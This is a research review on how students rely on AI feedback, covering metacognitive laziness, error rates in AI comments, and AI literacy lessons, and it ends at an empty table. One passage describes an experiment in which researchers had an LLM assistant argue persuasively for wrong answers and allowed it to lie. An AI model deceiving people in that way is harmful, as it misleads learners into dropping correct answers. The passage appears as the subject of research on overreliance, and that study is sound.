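"Metacognitive laziness" means leaving AI to check one's understanding. The term comes from a trial described in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024).

The trial involved 117 university students writing in English, their second language. They spent two hours reading source material and writing a short essay on education in 2035, then had an hour to revise it. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of support for the revision:

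- No extra support.
- A chat with GPT-4, which had the readings, the marking criteria and the student's draft. The researchers set it up to give advice and not to write the essay.
- A live chat with an experienced teacher of academic writing.
- Checking tools that gave feedback on grammar, style, originality and content at the click of a button.

| Support | First draft (out of 25) | Gain from revision | Gain on knowledge test (percentage points) | Score on transfer test |
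|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 1.6 | 20 | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 13.5 | 3.6 | 19 | 78% |
| Human expert | 14.9 | 1.5 | 14 | 77% |
| Checking tools | 14.4 | 1.4 | 16 | 78% |

The ChatGPT group's essays improved significantly more than those of the other three groups, but they had started as the weakest drafts and so had more room to improve. After revision they averaged 17.1, compared with 16.3 for students with no support. Fan and colleagues also noticed some students pasting in example sentences from ChatGPT, so not all of the improvement came from acting on advice.

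The groups did not differ significantly in knowledge or transfer, but neither test measured what students had learned about revising essays. The knowledge test covered AI in education, and the transfer test consisted of multiple-choice questions about AI in healthcare.

The groups did not differ in motivation either, according to a questionnaire they took afterwards. Students with ChatGPT rated their effort at 3.9 out of 5 on average, and students with no support rated theirs at 3.8. Later writers have sometimes overstated these results. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* cites the trial as evidence about "frequent use" of AI and to support the idea that offloading can stunt intrinsic motivation, but the students used ChatGPT for only one hour, and their motivation was no lower than that of the other groups.

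### Laziness or efficiency

The evidence for laziness comes from software that recorded students' page views, clicks, mouse movements and keystrokes. Fan and colleagues classified these actions as learning processes. For example, they counted scrolling through the marking criteria as orientation and looking at the timer as monitoring.

During the revision, students with ChatGPT planned and monitored about as often as students with no support. They consulted the instructions and criteria more often and wrote more, but read less of the source material. The two groups differed more in the order of their activities. After writing or checking something, students with ChatGPT tended to go back to it, while students with no support moved between their draft, the readings and the instructions. Students with the human expert also moved between the instructions and checking their work more than the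 ChatGPT group did. Fan and colleagues highlighted differences of more than 10% in the probability of moving from one activity to another, but did not report whether these could be due to chance.

The software also couldn't detect what students were thinking about while they chatted. It counted opening the checking tools after writing as evaluation, but put every ChatGPT conversation under "other", so a student who asked ChatGPT whether the essay connected its three topics would not have been counted as evaluating it. This rule is probably part of the reason the group with checking tools appeared to evaluate its work the most. GPT-4 also produced some of that group's feedback, so the trial doesn't show that AI feedback in general reduces self-checking.

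Even if students do check their work less, that might be efficient. If ChatGPT has told a student that the draft ignores one of the three topics, the student doesn't need to search the criteria for the same fault. This does harm only if the student later can't find such faults alone or doesn't bother to look. Fan and colleagues could have tested this by having every group revise a second essay without support. If the ChatGPT group had become lazy, it should have found fewer faults than the others. The trial by Ates came closer to such a test. Students who got AI comments straight away had the lowest self-regulation scores, though not significantly lower than students with peer feedback.

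How students use the effort they save also matters. Contractor and Reyes attribute part of the learning gain in their Middlebury trial to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information. The students in Fan and colleagues' trial read less when they had ChatGPT, so they don't seem to have used any saved effort in the same way.

According to AlphaGalileo's *Metacognitive Laziness and Artificial Intelligence*, a later team from Hong Kong and Monash University defines metacognitive laziness more broadly, as delegating goal setting, comprehension monitoring and reflective evaluation to AI. Under that definition, a student who delegates a routine check to make time for harder thinking is lazy even if they learn more. Fan and colleagues are more cautious. They describe the laziness as "potential" and acknowledge that their trial had no measure designed to detect it.

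### Giving up once the AI is gone

Liu and colleagues measured persistence more directly, by counting how often people skipped a problem. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants were not necessarily students.

In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 increasingly difficult fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and all participants faced three more problems alone. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score, so the researchers treat skipping a problem as a decision not to try.

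The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice materials for the SAT, a US college admissions test. Each took about 15 minutes. The table gives results for the three final problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
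| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who'd had access to AI solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments, with effect sizes of 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42. They also skipped significantly more problems in the first and third experiments, but not in the second.

The second fractions experiment is more trustworthy than the first. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, to remove those who couldn't do fractions at all. But people with AI could pass this test by copying. The exclusions, which also covered people who failed an attention check, removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group, so the comparison group lost many more of its weakest members. In the second, they gave a short test before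 the AI appeared, and excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The gap in skipping shrank to 3 points, or about one extra skipped problem for every 11 people.

Skipping can explain only about half of the drop in performance. In the first experiment, the solve rate of people who'd had AI was 17 points lower, but their skip rate was 9 points higher. The remaining 8 points were wrong answers from people who tried. A simple explanation for these wrong answers is lack of practice, because the comparison group had worked through every earlier problem and seen the correct solution after each mistake. Lack of practice could also explain some of the skipping, since people have more reason to skip problems they find hard.

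Liu and colleagues suggest two other reasons why people gave up. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels unusually slow. People who rarely struggle may never find out what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them.

In the second experiment, the researchers also asked people how they had used the AI.

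| Main use of the AI | Share of AI group | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 12% | 89% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the comparison group, which solved 77% and skipped 7%. The three kinds of user scored similarly on the initial test, so ability is less likely to explain the difference. But they chose how to use the AI, and people who ask for hints in a low-paid online study may be more conscientious.

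These experiments are good evidence that easy answers can make people do less immediately afterwards. They don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or through a school year. The flat payment also gave people little reason to persist, whereas a student in an exam loses marks by leaving a question blank.

Evidence from real coursework suggests that students save effort selectively. On the ALEKS maths platform, students sped up mainly on word problems. FutureEd's *From the Field* points out that their performance on graph problems did not get worse, though a general unwillingness to work should have affected graph problems too.

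### What students ask chatbots to do

*How to Design Around Cognitive Offloading* (Hardman, 2026) describes a study by Cui and colleagues of 120 AI conversations that 24 university students had for their own coursework. The students explained to the researchers the reasoning behind each of their 688 messages, and the researchers classified the thinking involved.

In 127 messages, students used AI to replace their own thinking, for instance by pasting in an assignment and taking whatever came back. None of these messages showed a student evaluating an idea or developing it further, the kinds of thinking that ranked highest in the classification. This is not very surprising, because a message in which the student had judged an idea would be unlikely to count as replacement. Such thinking may also be rare in students' messages generally. If it appeared in only 2% of them, a random set of 127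 would contain no examples of it about 8% of the time.

A comparison of the same students in different situations is more informative. Replacement made up 64.6% of their AI use when they were working for deadlines and grades, but 5.3% when they were exploring something out of interest. The tasks probably differed in other ways too, but such a large gap suggests that students' goals matter a lot. Hardman's conclusion that offloading is "the default" is harder to accept because replacement made up 18% of the messages, although a student who pastes in a whole assignment may need only one message to hand over a lot of work.

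*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students' ChatGPT conversations, grouped the conversations by the sequence of thinking skills in the student's messages. It classified the skills using Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks them from remembering facts up to evaluating and creating. Remembering dominated 74 conversations, understanding 70 and applying 20, and no group centred on a higher skill. However, if a student asks ChatGPT for a date while working on a difficult argument in another window, the log contains only the simple question.

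*What the submission does not show* (2026) examined offloading in university-style mathematics by comparing students' AI chats with the work they handed in. In 17 chats, students told the AI to solve the problem. In 16 of these, the student's submission stayed close to the AI's answer, and nine students submitted it unchanged. Across the wider set of chats, students divided the work in different ways, but they most consistently had the AI write the solution and kept at most the editing for themselves. A student might therefore work out an argument and let the AI write it up, missing practice in writing mathematics but not necessarily in reasoning.

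### How students describe their own habits

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities in spring 2025. Students rated statements about how much they trusted and used generative AI in their coursework, and about three habits: reflecting on their own understanding, wanting to know why things work, and thinking critically.

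Students who trusted AI more also used it more, and those who used it more reported weaker thinking habits. The path coefficient from AI use to reflection was −0.66, so a student 1 SD above average in AI use would be expected to score 0.66 SD below average in reflection. The coefficients were −0.41 for critical thinking and −0.21 for the need to understand. Students who were keen on technology, comfortable with risk and confident with computers were more prone to this pattern, and experience with AI did not protect them.

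Students answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether their AI use or their habits came first. AI use may weaken reflection, but students who dislike reflecting may also turn to AI more, and a heavy workload could cause both. Choudhuri and colleagues built their model with AI use influencing the habits because their theory runs that way, but a model with the opposite direction could fit the same answers. They acknowledge that they found associations, not causes, although elsewhere they write that AI use "affected" students' thinking.

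The link between AI use and reflection is also suspiciously strong. The two scored 0.81 on a measure of overlap where 0.90 would suggest that both sets of questions measure the same thing, and few habits of mind are so closely tied to the use of one tool. Some students may have answered both sets from a general attitude to AI or to studying, though standard checks for this kind of bias found no problem. The need to understand and critical thinking scored only 0.07 on the same measure, so the three habits don't seem to vary together.

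Wang and Zhang surveyed 912 students in China, Europe and the United States in three waves, asking first about their attitude to AI and, two weeks later, about how they used it. Hardman's *The "Cognitive Offloading" Paradox* reports that they found a U-shaped relationship between offloading and learning, though they had expected offloading to go with less learning. Students who used AI for occasional small jobs learned less than students who didn't use it. The deepest learning was among students who delegated whole categories of supporting work, such as summarising sources, and spent the time they saved on questioning and building arguments. Asking at different times makes the order of events clearer, but the link may still arise because keen students both plan their AI use well and report learning more.

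### When AI makes writing harder

A study from Iowa State University found that students may need to think more carefully when they write with AI. The Jerusalem Post reports that Abram Anders and Emily Dux Speltz followed 38 undergraduates from 22 majors through an experimental course called "AI and Writing", which ran in autumn 2023 and autumn 2024. The researchers analysed the reflections students wrote after exercises and projects with AI.

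This is quite believable, because a writer using a chatbot has to explain what they want, compare versions and decide what to keep, which they don't have to do when they write a sentence themselves. But the students were taking a course on these skills, and writing reflections for it probably made them think harder about their choices. Their reflections can't show how hard they would have worked on the same projects without AI, or how hard students work when they use a chatbot the night before a deadline.

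*Cognitive Offloading to AI* describes a 2024 experiment by Stadler, Bannert and Sailer in which university students researched a scientific question with either ChatGPT or Google. Those with ChatGPT reported less mental effort and reasoned less well. Choudhuri and colleagues describe an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which students writing with AI showed less activity in brain networks associated with creativity and cognitive control, and later remembered less of what they had written. Liu and colleagues say that experiment had a small sample.

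The Iowa State students and the laboratory students had different tasks. Students using a search engine have to open pages and compare them, while ChatGPT can do that for them. The Iowa State writing course assigned students to work with AI, so the AI could not easily do that work for them. More mental effort isn't always useful. Hardman suggests that the occasional users in Wang and Zhang's survey learned least because they kept all of their usual work and had to manage the AI as well.

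### Which findings concern feedback

Most of this research measured something other than how students behave after AI comments on their work.

| Study | Evidence of effort or self-checking | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Recorded behaviour, plus a questionnaire on motivation | Advised on a finished draft |
| Liu and colleagues | Recorded behaviour | Gave answers or hints on request |
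| Cui and colleagues | Messages, plus students' explanations of them | Whatever students asked for |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | Self-report | General use in coursework |
| Wang and Zhang | Self-report | General use in studying |
| Anders and Dux Speltz | Self-report, in written reflections | Helped with writing throughout |

Only Fan and colleagues tested feedback, and they recorded students' behaviour while the AI was still available. Liu and colleagues recorded behaviour after the AI was removed, but their AI gave answers rather than feedback. An experiment combining the two would give students AI comments on several drafts, remove the AI, and record how long they spend looking for faults in the next draft before they hand it in.

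## Do students notice when AI feedback is wrong?

Students often miss mistakes in AI feedback. In the most direct test so far, students accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions they got on their own drafts, compared with 81% of the sound ones. Students also leave a lot of AI feedback unused, including much that is correct.

### How often AI feedback is wrong

Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, checked all 2,389 comments that GPT-4 wrote on a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich. GPT-4 had the correct solutions, but 7% of its comments contained an error, defined as anything that might mislead a first-term student. The rate was 2.6% for comments on right answers and 11% for comments on wrong ones. Seventy students took the exam, so each got two or three faulty comments on average.

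AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, tested a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on handwritten exams from a computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia. Its feedback was accurate for 97.8% of answers that earned full marks and 92.8% of those that lost marks. AlGhamdi taught the course and was the only judge of the feedback, which covered 20 exam papers. The two exams are too different to show how much the models have improved. In both, though, feedback was wrong three or four times as often on answers with mistakes, where students most need it to be accurate.

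Comments on writing are harder to check because there is no answer key. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 76 suggestions that GPT-4.1 wrote when asked for sound advice on students' proposals. Five of them (about 7%) had problems, though three of the five only overstated a theoretical claim.

If 7% of comments are wrong and the errors are independent, a student who gets ten comments has about an even chance of seeing at least one wrong comment (1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 0.52). But errors can cluster. In Munich, two repeated mistakes accounted for 64 of the 167 faulty comments. Older models did worse on some tasks. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which half of 30 LLM explanations of errors in beginners' programs contained an incorrect statement.

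Many of the errors come from misreading the task or the student's work. In Munich, GPT-4 took figures from the wrong table and treated a yes-or-no question about having children as a count of children. It also rejected an answer of 0.3021 euros because the model solution gave 30 cents. Claude sometimes matched keywords in an answer without judging whether the student understood them, and had trouble with hand-drawn diagrams. *Evaluating Generative AI Feedback in Classroom Assessment* (Yu, 2025), a synthesis of 33 research reviews, reports that AI sometimes applies criteria that don't exist or describes a structure the student's work doesn't have.

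Herklotz and colleagues expect most students to notice an error like the one about 30 cents, but not a fluent explanation that gets a concept wrong. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research by Li and colleagues finding that students have particular trouble detecting feedback that calls a wrong answer right. This makes sense, because students have less reason to recheck an answer that was marked right. Claude's errors leaned slightly toward generous marking, with students getting an average of 0.68 more marks out of 20 from Claude than from AlGhamdi.

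### Flawed suggestions on students' own drafts

In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students in a data science course at a US university wrote a short proposal for a data analysis. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. The others recommended an irrelevant data source, misinterpreted possible results, or proposed an unsuitable structure. The screen showed the usual warning that AI can make mistakes.

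In one group, 65 students simply accepted or rejected each suggestion. They accepted 81% of the sound suggestions and 65% of the flawed ones, a difference of only 16 percentage points. Almost a third accepted all eight suggestions. Those who did typically spent 53 seconds on their decisions, while the others spent about two minutes.

Another group had to write down why they accepted or rejected each suggestion. Students who accepted flawed suggestions mostly gave vague approval or applied a general rule, such as "extra evidence always nice" for the invented theory. Some repeated the suggestion's stated benefits. Those who rejected the faulty interpretation of results had usually spotted the flaw in its logic. But students who rejected the irrelevant data or the unsuitable structure often wrote only that the change was unnecessary, so a rejection doesn't prove that the student noticed the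 mistake.

The 65% may be higher than it would be for real coursework. Students did the exercise anonymously, so accepting a bad suggestion had no consequences for them, and the suggestion to move a hypothesis further down the page was poor advice but not a serious error. Still, the Estonian students solving maths puzzles in Puppart and Aru's experiment also accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers.

### Following ChatGPT in a quiz

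*Do Students Rely on AI?* covers mistakes that ChatGPT made on its own. In autumn 2023, 182 university students used ChatGPT during quizzes in science, maths and economics, asking for help with problems rather than comments on their attempts. The study classified each of the 315 conversations by whether ChatGPT was correct, whether its reply addressed the student's question, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right.

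| ChatGPT's reply | Conversations | Students who followed it | Right final answer if followed | Right final answer if not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 62% | 50% | 43% |
| Correct but irrelevant | 47 | 4% | 1 of 2 | 13% |
| Wrong | 56 | 54% | 57% | 35% |

Students followed correct, relevant replies only slightly more often than wrong ones. The gap was 8 points, which could easily be due to chance because so few replies were wrong. Students were much better at recognising irrelevant replies.

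Students could accept correct feedback and still misapply it. One student got the correct formula for entropy, which divides heat by temperature, but divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently using degrees Celsius instead of kelvins.

Students who followed wrong replies got the right answer more often than those who followed correct ones, possibly because of how the replies were labelled. The study counted self-contradictory replies as wrong, including one in which ChatGPT gave both −617.00 and −618.67 as the result of a calculation. The second figure is right, so a student could have followed this "wrong" reply and answered correctly. GPT-4o also did most of the labelling, and it agreed with human experts a little over 85% of the time. The figures in the table are therefore approximate.

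### Who accepts bad advice

In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 University of Florida undergraduates 14 programming problems, each with a recommendation from an AI assistant. Eight recommendations were accurate, and six contained planted errors such as a missing bracket or a faulty loop. The paper reports correlations but not how often students accepted the errors.

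Students who rated their programming knowledge more highly rejected less of the good advice (correlation −0.44). However, none of the traits measured beforehand, including knowledge of programming and AI, was significantly related to accepting bad advice. With 50 students, only correlations of about 0.28 or more reach significance, so the study could have missed a modest link. Students also rated their own knowledge, and people who know little about AI may not realise it.

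Correlations in the paper covered by the University of Florida's *UF researcher explores 'appropriate' student reliance on AI* show that less confident students turned down correct AI help more often. They don't support the article's claim that these students unknowingly accepted errors.

Students who accepted more errors trusted the assistant more afterwards (0.44) and were more satisfied with it (0.35). Pitts and colleagues suggest a "false-confidence loop", in which each accepted suggestion increases trust and so makes the student less careful with the next. A simpler explanation is that students who hadn't noticed any errors had no reason to be dissatisfied. The researchers measured trust in this assistant only at the end, so the study can't show whether students trusted it before they accepted its errors or only afterwards.

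### Assistants that are always wrong

A student who uses the same chatbot all year might gradually learn how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* The participants were psychology undergraduates at a US university in the first three experiments and adults recruited online in the fourth.

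Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of their answers with an LLM assistant for up to five minutes each, and could change their minds. The assistant was responding to answers they had already given, though this wasn't feedback on coursework. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

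The table shows how often participants switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Average confidence in original answer | Learned the right answer after each conversation | Switched, if assistant had always been right | Switched, if assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21% | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | 23% | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | 95% | Yes | 67% | 21% |
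| Third | 95% | No | 38% | 48% |

When participants learned the right answers as they went along, they relied less on an assistant that had been wrong. When they didn't, the assistant's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it. Across all the assistants in those conditions, the LLM led participants to change 89% of the answers they held with low confidence and 44% of those they held with high confidence.

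The 44% in the third experiment is more worrying, because participants had started with the right answer and were almost certain of it, and the assistant always argued for the wrong one. In the second experiment, the assistant was right in about half of the final conversations, and people who are nearly guessing would often switch anyway, perhaps 40% of the time by the researchers' method.

Participants resisted some of the false claims. In the third experiment, those who never learned the right answers accepted the assistant's answer in 81% of the earlier disagreements where it was right and 48% of those where it was wrong. But resisting the assistant on those questions did not make them significantly more cautious in the last conversation.

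This matters most for novices, who are often unsure whether their own work is right. Students also rarely find out which AI comments were mistaken, because a teacher's mark arrives weeks later and covers the whole essay, including changes the student made without AI. More confidence wouldn't necessarily protect students. Of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong, although the researchers had chosen difficult questions.

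Explanations made the AI more persuasive. In the third experiment, participants switched answers 42% of the time after a conversation, compared with 17% after a message that only stated the answer. The reasons given in AI feedback could likewise make a wrong comment more convincing.

Ordinary AI feedback is probably less persuasive than these assistants, because the researchers told the LLM to be as convincing as possible and allowed it to lie. Participants also earned nothing extra for being right. But in the first two experiments, the researchers warned participants that the advisor might be wrong and told them to think critically, and the second group still switched 89% of the time.

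### Distrusting AI and using it anyway

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still switched to its answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives reasons other than trust that people rely on AI, such as saving time and reducing workload.

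In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but often avoided asking them for help because they feared looking incompetent. One student knew that AI makes mistakes but used it "way more than I probably should" because it was private and nobody would judge them. Another said AI was the only option when they were stuck at 2 a.m.

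Eight interviews can't show how common these reasons are. The reasons also explain why students use a chatbot but not why they accept its wrong comments, since a student could ask for feedback every night and still check each suggestion. But students who use AI because it is private and always available won't necessarily use it less if they learn that it makes mistakes, since some already know this.

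### The same feedback under a different name

Students can't always tell whether AI or a person wrote their feedback. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), students in a writing course distinguished AI comments from human ones every time, but in another comparison, they identified LLM feedback correctly only 51% of the time. A label can therefore change what students believe about a comment.

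Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, tested how labeling feedback as AI or human affected 148 adults, recruited online, who were learning to make graphics with code. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback from the same instructions and tailored it to each person's code. Two groups saw the feedback labeled as AI, one after five seconds and the other after a minute. A third group saw it after a minute, labeled as coming from a human teaching assistant.

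Of the 50 people whose feedback was labelled as human, 23 didn't believe the label. The other 27 spent 28% longer on each part of the tutorial than people who waited equally long for feedback labelled as AI, but this difference (0.61 SD) was not significant after correction for testing several outcomes. The 23 who didn't believe the label wrote shorter and simpler programs than people whose feedback was labelled as AI, and 26% said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7–10% in the other groups.

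Morris and Maes randomly assigned the labels, but not whether people believed them, so suspicious people may have been less engaged to begin with, although the two groups looked similar in the initial survey. The result for timing is firmer because timing was randomly assigned. People who waited a minute for AI-labelled feedback wrote more complex code than those who got it in five seconds, by 0.55 SD, perhaps because the wait gave them time to think. The experiment measured effort and the code people wrote, so it doesn't show whether a human label makes people more likely to accept a mistake.

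### Why students ignore some comments and accept others

Students also ignore a lot of AI feedback. In a large undergraduate course, 433 students reviewed each other's work and got AI comments on 7,670 of their reviews, but only 9% of the AI's suggestions led to revisions. The comments were mostly positive, so many students may have had little reason to revise. Less accurate comments and less positive ones were both more likely to lead to a revision. Perhaps students noticed the inaccurate comments because something in them seemed to need correcting. Critical comments may also be wrong more often, as they were in the Munich exam, and they give students more to do. The revision rate doesn't show whether students adopted the AI's errors or fixed a review that the AI had misunderstood.

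Other students have been more selective. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which students rejected more than 40% of the AI's comments on their academic writing but less than 20% of their instructors', without knowing who had written them. The students must have been reacting to what the comments said, though some of the rejected comments may have been right.

Effort probably explains part of the difference between these results. In the trial by Tao and colleagues, students only had to select a suggestion and the AI rewrote the draft, so accepting was easier than checking. Students who have to revise the draft themselves can save effort by ignoring the comment. The same student might therefore accept nearly everything in one program and almost nothing in another, without judging the feedback any differently.

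Whether students catch a mistake also depends on what they can check. If a chatbot wrongly tells a history student that the second paragraph has no evidence, the student can reread the paragraph. If it gives a wrong date, the student can look it up, if they think to. But if it gives a plausible but false explanation of why bread prices rose before the French Revolution, a student new to the period may have no reason to doubt it.

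## Does AI literacy instruction make students rely on AI more wisely?

AI literacy lessons can change how much AI output students accept, but it is still unclear whether they help students judge it better. In a small Estonian experiment, students who read a short text about ChatGPT rejected more of its correct answers and accepted nearly as many of its wrong ones. A two-hour workshop in France had more promising results, but mostly in how students questioned a chatbot. Neither study tested how students respond to AI comments on their own work.

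### What the lessons contain

AI literacy lessons typically cover how models work, how they fail, how to write prompts, how to check the output, and ethical questions such as bias and privacy. In June 2026 the OECD and the European Commission presented the final version of the AILit Framework, which sets out what primary and secondary students should learn about AI. It lists 19 competences in four domains: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* says the framework complements an assessment of media and AI literacy planned for PISA in 2029.

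Two of the 19 competences apply directly to AI feedback. One is deciding whether to accept, revise or reject AI output. For example, beginners compare an AI's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher taught, and advanced students check an AI's account of a historical event against trusted sources.

The other is getting useful feedback from AI. Beginners compare two prompts that ask for feedback on the same idea. Advanced students compare an early draft with a version revised using AI feedback, mark which changes came from the AI and which were their own, and explain which suggestions they used, adapted or ignored. This is similar to the memo the hybrid group wrote in the trial by Ates.

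Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, reports that more than 2,000 people commented on a 2025 draft. The final framework gives more weight to self-regulation and to deciding when not to use AI, which should help reduce dependence on it. But the framework only sets goals for lessons, and researchers still need to test whether the lessons achieve them.

### Asking students how literate they are

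The easiest way to measure AI literacy is to ask students how much they know. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of AI literacy measures, found three direct comparisons between people's ratings of their own AI literacy and their scores on a test of it. The average correlation was 0.055, which means self-ratings account for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. The true figure is uncertain, because all three comparisons came from one research programme and the confidence interval includes zero. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, also describe a mismatch between self-reports and objective tests.

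Self-ratings do no better at predicting what students do with AI. Before the tasks in the French study, Clerc and colleagues asked students in a questionnaire, among other things, whether they knew ChatGPT's limits and found its answers reliable. The scores had almost no correlation (0.01) with the quality of the students' later work with a chatbot, and they didn't reliably predict whether students accepted poor prompts. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, students with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling good prompts from poor ones.

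A school that surveys its students after an AI course could therefore find that they feel much better informed even though their behaviour hasn't changed. Behaviour could also change more than the survey answers suggest. The French workshop changed what students did more clearly than it changed their answers to the questionnaire.

### Do people who know more about AI rely on it better?

Many researchers expect so. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) argues that higher AI literacy doesn't reduce students' use of AI but redirects it towards checking and critical evaluation. Puppart and Aru cite some support from outside education. In a 2021 study, clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended than those who were "extremely familiar" with it. But following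 fewer recommendations is an improvement only if the rejected ones were wrong. Puppart and Aru also cite a more relevant 2023 study, in which people who knew more about AI tended to follow fewer wrong recommendations and reject fewer correct ones.

Some newer findings fit this view less well. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, had 246 people use ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from the US Law School Admission Test. On average, they got 13 right but thought they had got 16.5. People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21.

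Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* includes an overly broad claim from Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The questionnaire's scales for critical appraisal and practical use of AI had no significant link with overestimation. The third scale, technical understanding, accounted for only about 4% of the variation. It was also a self-rating, like the estimated score, so people who generally think well of themselves would rate themselves highly on both even if their knowledge of AI made no difference.

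People in this study could hardly tell their right answers from their wrong ones. They were 82% confident on average when they were right and 77% confident when they were wrong. Those who felt more knowledgeable about AI were slightly more confident, but none of the three literacy scales was related to how well people could tell when they were right.

Manikonda, Si and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning*, surveyed 118 students on AI-related courses at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in the United States. Students who more often turned to AI before thinking alone, searching or asking an instructor ("early reliance") also reported more harm from AI, such as stress, lower motivation and weaker critical thinking. This link was stronger among students who were better at evaluating AI. The slope was close to zero (0.03) for students with lower evaluation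 literacy, 0.36 at the average and 0.69 for those with higher evaluation literacy.

Perhaps students who think hard about AI's output are also more likely to notice when it harms them, and the others could be suffering just as much harm without reporting it. The measure could also explain the result. Most of its questions asked how important students thought it was to check AI output, and the average answer was 3.5 out of 4. A student one SD above average had given nearly every question the top rating, which may reflect how they fill in surveys more than how they check AI. Manikonda and colleagues didn't test the students' judgement or their learning.

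In *GenAI or Teacher?*, presented at a conference in April 2026, 73 university students rated AI and teacher feedback before and after learning which was which. At first they rated the two about equally. Once they knew the source, they lowered their ratings of the AI feedback and raised their ratings of the teacher's. Students with higher AI literacy and feedback literacy rated the AI feedback more positively, and feedback literacy was the stronger predictor.

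Literate students could have rated the feedback higher because they judged the comments and ignored the label, but they could equally have trusted AI more. Higher ratings show good judgement only if the comments deserved them. Feedback literacy's stronger link to the ratings suggests that knowing how to use criticism matters more to students' opinion of AI feedback than knowing about AI does.

Correlations like these can't show whether AI literacy lessons change how students rely on AI. Students who know a lot about AI have often used it a lot, and they may differ from their classmates in ability, confidence and interest in the subject. To test this, researchers have to teach some students and compare them with others who weren't taught.

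### Earlier success with short texts

Experiments with other kinds of AI had given reasons for optimism. Puppart and Aru describe a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin in which a short text warned people that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data. People who read the warning overrelied on the AI significantly less. In 2023 Morrill and Noetel reported that a five-minute text on AI literacy reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

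Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may not trust in the same way as ChatGPT. A chatbot also gives a fluent explanation with its answer, and explanations made wrong answers more persuasive in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Most earlier research on overreliance had involved university students. Puppart and Aru therefore tested a short text about ChatGPT on high school students.

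### Four minutes of reading in Estonia

Puppart and Aru invited 72 Estonian schools to take part in October 2024, and ten did. They analysed results from 36 students in their last year of high school. They said the study was about motivation in solving maths puzzles, so that students wouldn't be on guard for mistakes.

Nineteen randomly chosen students read a text explaining that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text. It also covered ChatGPT's limitations and gave advice on prompts and sensible use, with screenshots of real errors. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it. The other 17 read only the general introduction, which described what ChatGPT is good at and took them about a minute.

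All the students then went through eight puzzles from a maths competition for 7th and 8th graders. Each puzzle had a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution below it, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Students decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and if they declined, they chose from four others.

Students didn't need advanced maths to spot several of the errors. In one puzzle about weighing objects, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted its answer. In another, the four girls were 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old, but ChatGPT's working gave one girl's age as 6, and 21 students accepted that answer.

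| | Read the full text | Read only the introduction |
|---|---|---|
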